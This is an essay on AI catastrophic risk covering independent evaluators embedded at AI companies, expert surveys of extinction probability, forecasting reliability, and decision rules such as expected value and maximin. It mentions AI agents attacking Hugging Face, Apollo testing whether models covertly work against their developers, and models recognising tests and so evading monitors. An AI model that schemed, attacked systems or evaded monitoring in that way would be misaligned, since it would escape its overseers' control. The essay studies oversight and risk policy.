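Staff who stay have reasons to keep quiet. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the firings were justified, they may have made the remaining staff more cautious, so their silence is only weak evidence that they see nothing wrong.

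### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who call the warnings marketing often add that the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing. Seymour makes both charges in one article. Researchers can test at least part of the distraction charge.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in the journal PNAS, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

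The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about existential ones. If worrying more about catastrophe made people worry substantially less about immediate harms, a sample this large should have shown it.

However, the experiments measured what people reported after reading a few headlines. They didn't measure the effect of weeks of coverage like that of September 2026, or how editors, legislators and funders spend limited time and money, which was Brookings' concern.

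METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Catastrophic risk now clearly attracts serious funding, but nobody knows whether any of this money would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination or scams.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The main proposal for making the evidence more trustworthy is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies for long periods. On 12 September, three days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised a team of them ongoing, employee-like access, as part of a wider plan to slow AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included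 independent evaluation.

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in negotiations as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

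On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. The terms, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, are the closest so far to what either company promised. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four short pilots. The table compares the investigation of the Hugging Face attack with three of the newer arrangements, using details from Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

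| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Three people, six days | Seven questions about one attack | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, promised as ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
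| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

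OpenAI's other two pilots are also narrow. METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's pilots give evaluators far less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These restrictions matter because a worried employee may be the only person who knows where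 to look for a problem. As thezvi notes, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although such checks were central to Amodei's proposal.

OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. The pilots could still produce valuable findings, and Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what its terms prevented it from checking. But the arrangements are too recent to judge by results. Apollo's four months run into 2027, and METR's November reports on Anthropic came from a separate project that began before Amodei's promise.

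Anthropic has also chosen a less independent partner. The first evaluator it named was Accenture, which it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with.

METR avoids that conflict by relying on donations, but it has others. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisor.

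## Whether the probability of catastrophe can be estimated

In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific". A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would take priority over almost everything else a government does, but only if there is some reason to think the number is roughly right.

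Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they republished in October 2026, makes the most detailed case against governments basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on one-off events, and they accept that risk estimates may help companies and other private decision makers.

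### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, by calculating from a trusted model, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

An analyst who counts past cases has to choose a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Even for political events, several classes may fit. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can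 build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones because frequency varies regularly with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Even if that assumption were right, the estimate would not give the probability of losing control of the AI.

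The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or lower. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to help computers run. Carlsmith's 5% is also a judgement, although his list of premises makes it easier to inspect.

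Narayanan and Kapoor insist that probability estimates be justified because governments use them to restrict people. A state has to explain its restrictions, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. They hold that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download. This would harm people who benefit from open models, and a government would have to tell them why a guess about the future justifies the restriction.

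It is fair to demand reasons for a policy, but a government can give them without a validated method for estimating the probability of catastrophe. It could describe what the agents did to Hugging Face and explain why more capable agents might do worse, and its critics could dispute each step. Whether that argument is good enough to justify the policy doesn't depend on attaching a percentage to it. Applied strictly, the principle would also rule out many ordinary laws, because reasonable people reject the case for those too.

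### What people have estimated

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks them what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 result. The newest survey is from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

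Other studies cover different events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. In late 2025, MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the method, and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives figures for individual risks.

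| Who and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
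| LEAP experts, 2026 | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| MIT's experts, late 2025 | By 2030, dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 21.5% |

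The rows can't be ranked from least to most pessimistic because they cover different events. LEAP would count a disaster that left most of humanity alive, but not a permanent loss of human power in which no one died. The MIT study would count a loss of $100 billion, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

Respondents also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the 25th percentile in the December 2024 survey was 1% and the 75th was 25%. He concludes that there is no expert consensus here for an outsider to defer to, as they normally would.

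Individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In interviews that Palisade Research released after Coxon resigned, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers ["ridiculously high"]. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

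Surveys are better at measuring what people want than how likely a catastrophe is. In December 2024, 34% of researchers wanted AI progress to be faster than it was then, and 34% wanted it to be slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a separate survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys used different questions and may have reached different groups.

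### How the question and the sample change the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the danger of advanced AI in several ways. When asked how good or bad its effects would be, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. When asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. "Extremely bad" is, if anything, the broader category, so more researchers should have given it at least a 10% chance.

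Wording affects dates much more. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the survey's designers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. People whose answers shift by half a century depending on the wording probably don't have settled forecasts.

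The public's answers are also hard to reconcile. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). LEAP's members of the public gave only a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, a much broader category that includes any AI-driven event that destroyed humanity. Some poll respondents may have been thinking of dates after 2050, but it seems likelier that they used "somewhat likely" to express unease rather than a probability above 50%.

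Survey estimates depend on who answers as much as on how the question is worded. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their average answer was 50.5%. The question had changed slightly and two years had passed, but the audience had also chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample.

AI Impacts has its own selection problem, because only about 10% of the researchers it invited to its newest survey replied. The response rate for the 2023 survey was 15%, and a reader replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that researchers unconcerned about AI risk would be less likely to open the survey. The survey also probably under-represents people at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. Nobody knows how much these two effects would move the median.

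Someone can sincerely put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents called AI spreading false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

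### Why track records don't settle it

If nobody can justify an estimate directly, an official might still trust the forecasters with the best track records. This works well for elections and wars but not for very rare events, because a track record of ordinary length contains almost no information about who is right about them.

A short track record is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's estimates for rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters each answer 50 independent questions about unlikely events, and one gives every event a chance of 1 in 100 while the other gives 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of the events happens is 61% if the first forecaster is right and 99.5% if the second is. A record of 50 non-events therefore favours the second by only about 1.6 to 1. It would take about 300 questions, all without an event, to favour the second by 20 to 1. A single event would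 strongly favour the first, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk by waiting for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor construct a harder case, closer to an ordinary tournament, with questions about events of every probability. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives an answer below 1%. A judge would need about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would come out ahead. So many are needed because the two forecasters disagree on only 1 question in 100. A tournament of only rare events would need far fewer, but there is no set of independent AI catastrophes to ask about.

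They also suspect that forecasters lean towards high numbers, and they give three reasons. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world. In some circles, a high estimate shows commitment. Finally, they argue that one common scoring rule encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, because it imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. This last argument is weaker than the others. Someone who finds 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally plausible should report the average, about 1 in 200, which is much closer to the higher figure but not an exaggeration.

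Another obstacle is that it could take decades to learn whether a forecast of catastrophe was right. A study of superforecasters, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, tested them on events only up to about 300 days away. An AI won a leading forecasting competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September 2026, but its questions also covered only a few months. Researchers can avoid the wait by paying forecasters to predict one another's answers. But forecasters could then copy the published median from an earlier tournament, so their agreement may show only that they have read the same report.

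### Who predicted AI progress best

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked against results, and most have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

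Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

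Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, and several other forecasts were close. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models scored 20 points higher than forecasters expected. Many people were also overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% confident in. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

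The forecasting errors on Todd's long list may be less independent than they look. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts treat them as one large error, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. If those experts are right, the list shows that forecasters misjudged one trend, and it is weaker evidence of how well they would predict the next one.

His results still undermine one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They wrote that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, partly because trained forecasters had beaten subject experts in earlier research. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Their median estimate of 0.38% for extinction may therefore depend partly on their expectation that AI would progress slowly, which has turned out wrong.

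Estimates of the risk can depend strongly on how fast people expect AI to progress. In LEAP, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI remained a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. People with estimates like these who thought rapid progress unlikely and now think it likely should therefore raise their overall estimate.

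But nobody has tested whether those conditional estimates are accurate. Predicting capabilities mostly means extending a trend in test scores. Predicting a catastrophe also requires judging how difficult alignment is, whether companies would notice a hidden failure, and how governments would respond, and there are no comparable trends for those. Todd and most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right even though models improved much faster than they had predicted. That is a reason not to assume that greater capabilities will bring greater effects on schedule. Company leaders predicted capabilities most accurately, but that is no evidence that they are good at predicting extinction.

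LEAP's forecast of smaller disasters could eventually be a better test of forecasters' judgement. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. But the forecast would test judgement about accidents and attacks, not about a permanent loss of control.

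### Whether refusing a number helps

Governments have to choose a policy on AI even if they don't estimate the probability of catastrophe, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to support them, so NASA had to decide using rough and contested judgements.

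A decision can imply a probability of catastrophe even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $50 trillion in damage. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.4%. An official who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. The official might have other reasons to reject it, such as doubts about whether the rule would work or whether the state has the right to impose it, but should then cite those reasons rather than claim that the risk is unknowable.

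Narayanan and Kapoor make their own judgement about existential risk when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. In a comment under their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed), Aryeh Englander asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander replies that the policies should also help if it is high. That seems right, and choosing such policies requires at least some view of how high the risk might be.

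A range of estimates can be enough to make some of these choices. In a discussion on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher who works on AI risk models recommends starting with the decision and asking what level of risk would change it. For the $100 billion rule, anyone whose estimate is between 1% and 25%, the middle half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey, reaches the same answer. If the rule cost $5 trillion, it would be worthwhile only above 20%, so people within that range would reach different answers. The threshold for almost any policy falls within the full range of opinion, from LeCun's figure to Yampolskiy's.

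Words aren't necessarily clearer than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists at 46%, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 40%. A number makes it clear what someone believes, but not how worried a listener should be. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate was only 15%.

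Many risk estimates also include a guess about what governments will do, and giving a range instead of a single figure doesn't fix this. Some LEAP forecasters gave low figures because they expected warning shots to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. An official who cites such a figure as a reason not to make rules has misunderstood it. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no natural equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. A useful estimate therefore has to state which policy it assumes.

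### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even where scientists can calculate a tiny risk, the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to the result. They were writing about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

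P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument (A) is sound. Someone deciding whether to switch on the machine needs P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, which also accounts for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader finds its argument very solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a billion to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

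A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of administered drugs involve a dosing error. When errors are this common, extremely small probability estimates mean very little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, a number that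 no human argument is reliable enough to support.

For AI, the formula mainly limits how confident anyone can be in either direction. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind LeCun's estimate of 0.01% is wrong, and a 1% risk in that case, the total risk is about 0.11%, eleven times his estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind Yampolskiy's 99.9% is wrong, and an even chance of survival in that case, humanity's chance of survival rises from 0.1% to about 5%. A middling estimate changes much less in proportion. If Hubinger's argument supports 10%, and there is a 30% chance that it is flawed and a 2% risk in that case, the result is 7.6%.

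The corrections in these examples are all invented. A model can't give the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who uses the formula has to estimate both by judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies again. The formula can show that an estimate of 1 in a billion is far too confident, but it can't show whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Ord and colleagues suggest reducing the uncertainty by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. With the other figures from the collider example unchanged, the total risk would drop from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. An AI company might similarly argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and also that the company's monitors would catch an attempt.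 But if both claims rely on tests that the model can recognise, one hidden flaw could undermine both.

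## Rules for deciding before the evidence is conclusive

An official who can't tell whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10% still has to decide what to do about it. Whether anyone has proved a danger is a separate question from whether to act against it. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis starts antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, because an unnecessary course does little harm and a day's delay can kill. A government with conclusive proof of a small harm can also sensibly leave it alone if every remedy would be worse.

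Unlike proof, a good decision depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence. Several rules combine the two, and they lead to different decisions about AI.

### Expected value

Economists usually start by comparing the average benefit of a measure with its cost. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L. A safety measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The rule is to act if

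p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C / (r × L). The measure is worth its cost if the risk is higher than that.

Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and would remove 20% of the risk. At $1 million per life, the loss of eight billion lives comes to $8,000 trillion. The break-even probability is then 1 / (0.2 × 8,000), or 0.0625%, about 1 in 1,600.

Forecasters' track records can't show whether the risk is above or below that figure, because they barely distinguish estimates of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. The table shows the expected benefit of the $1 trillion measure under three published estimates of the risk.

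| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit if the measure removes 20% of the risk | Benefit if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit | $0.16 trillion | $0.008 trillion |
| 0.38%, superforecasters' median in 2022 | $6.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 3%, AI experts' median in 2022 | $48 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

On the superforecasters' estimate, the measure is justified if it removes 20% of the risk but not if it removes 1%. People argue much more about the size of the risk, p, than about the share a measure would remove, r. But r matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for a pause or a licensing rule. It could even be negative if a rule moved development to less careful companies.

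A measure can also pass this test without being the best use of the money. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that anyone seriously worried that AI will help someone build a supervirus should also want stronger public health institutions and liability rules that discourage people from making such viruses. These measures would help however the virus was designed, and they might reduce the risk more per dollar than a rule about AI.

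The best-known weakness of the expected value rule is that doubling L halves the break-even probability, and L has no obvious limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* states the underlying principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Benthall notes that extinction would cost all the lives that people might otherwise live until the sun burns out. If counting those lives made L a million times larger, the break-even probability in the example would fall to about 1 in 1.6 billion. Hardly any argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is smaller than that, so the rule would justify a $1 trillion measure against almost any imaginable route to extinction.

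*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 essay in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that once the AI debate counts extinction as a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is a poor guide to its probability.

One answer is to count only people who are alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that the argument from future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on it. But they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The $8,000 trillion in the example follows their approach by leaving out future generations. Counting only people alive today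 keeps L within familiar limits, but the official still needs some idea of p and r.

### An economic model that takes the risk as given

The largest drawback of restricting AI may be the benefits people would give up. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones includes those benefits in a model. He assumes a value for existential risk, rather than estimating it, and works out what a government would do if it wanted to maximise everyone's expected well-being.

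In the simpler version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's annual consumption. Starting to use AI is therefore worthwhile if six times the annual risk is less than 10%, so the risk must be below about 1.7% a year. Under this rule, society should go ahead if the risk is 1% a year but never start if it is 2%. Jones calls both figures "completely made up", but nobody could confidently rule out either.

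How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With this utility function and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best choice in the model is to use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold over that time, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

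Many economists assume instead that consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. In one of Jones's versions, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so infinite wealth would raise their well-being by only a sixth. In that case, society should stop using AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

A more detailed version of the model treats AI as a single gamble, with all the danger at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting, first for faster growth alone and then for faster growth with medical advances that halve the death rate. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

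| Value of extra consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly, close to log utility (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to them. Someone who accepts a risk of dying in exchange for a lower risk of dying later gives up some expected years of life to gain others.

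When γ is 2, the risk worth taking is 5% if AI only speeds up growth, and about 30% if it also halves the death rate. The median estimate in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, 10%, falls between the two. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to take it, because one expects AI to bring larger medical gains.

Giving more weight to future people can also justify either extreme caution or recklessness, depending on which benefits of AI the modeller assumes. If AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from about 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

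Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Many people think extinction is worse, as Jones acknowledges, and they would want lower limits than those in the table.

The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that development will go ahead and asks what it would be worth paying to reduce the danger. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. Spending can't remove all the risk, so Jones makes assumptions about how much it would help. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output every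 year, even without counting the benefit to future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

That result is easier to act on than the table of acceptable gambles, because it doesn't require anyone to stop AI. But like the basic formula, it depends on numbers that nobody has the data to check. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a year's national output would remove half of that removable part.

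### Precaution and the worst case

Both the formula and Jones's models require a probability. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people sometimes can't assign one, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI may be such a case. In *‘We simply do not know’*, a phrase he takes from John Maynard Keynes, he asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

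The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require knowing any probabilities. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take option B, because the extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot.

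The example works because little besides the shooting is at stake. John Rawls, the philosopher who made the rule famous, thought it appropriate when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum, and find the worst outcome unacceptable. Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on those conditions and added that the threat must be credible.

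For regulation in general, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea, but he finds it attractive in four situations:

- The worst outcome is very bad and not improbable.
- It is highly improbable, but so bad that avoiding it is still worth the cost on average.
- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, which statisticians call a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

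In the first two situations, expected value already favors acting. Maximin is most useful in the last, where there is no probability with which to calculate an expected value. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of AI risk, the expected value argument for restrictions is weaker but the maximin argument is stronger, so their point doesn't show that people can ignore the danger.

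Even then, Sunstein would first ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Extinction is clearly far worse than anything a safety rule is likely to cause. But he expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition that people care little about the gains isn't met. He calls very large but unlikely benefits "miracles" and sees them as the positive counterpart of worst cases.

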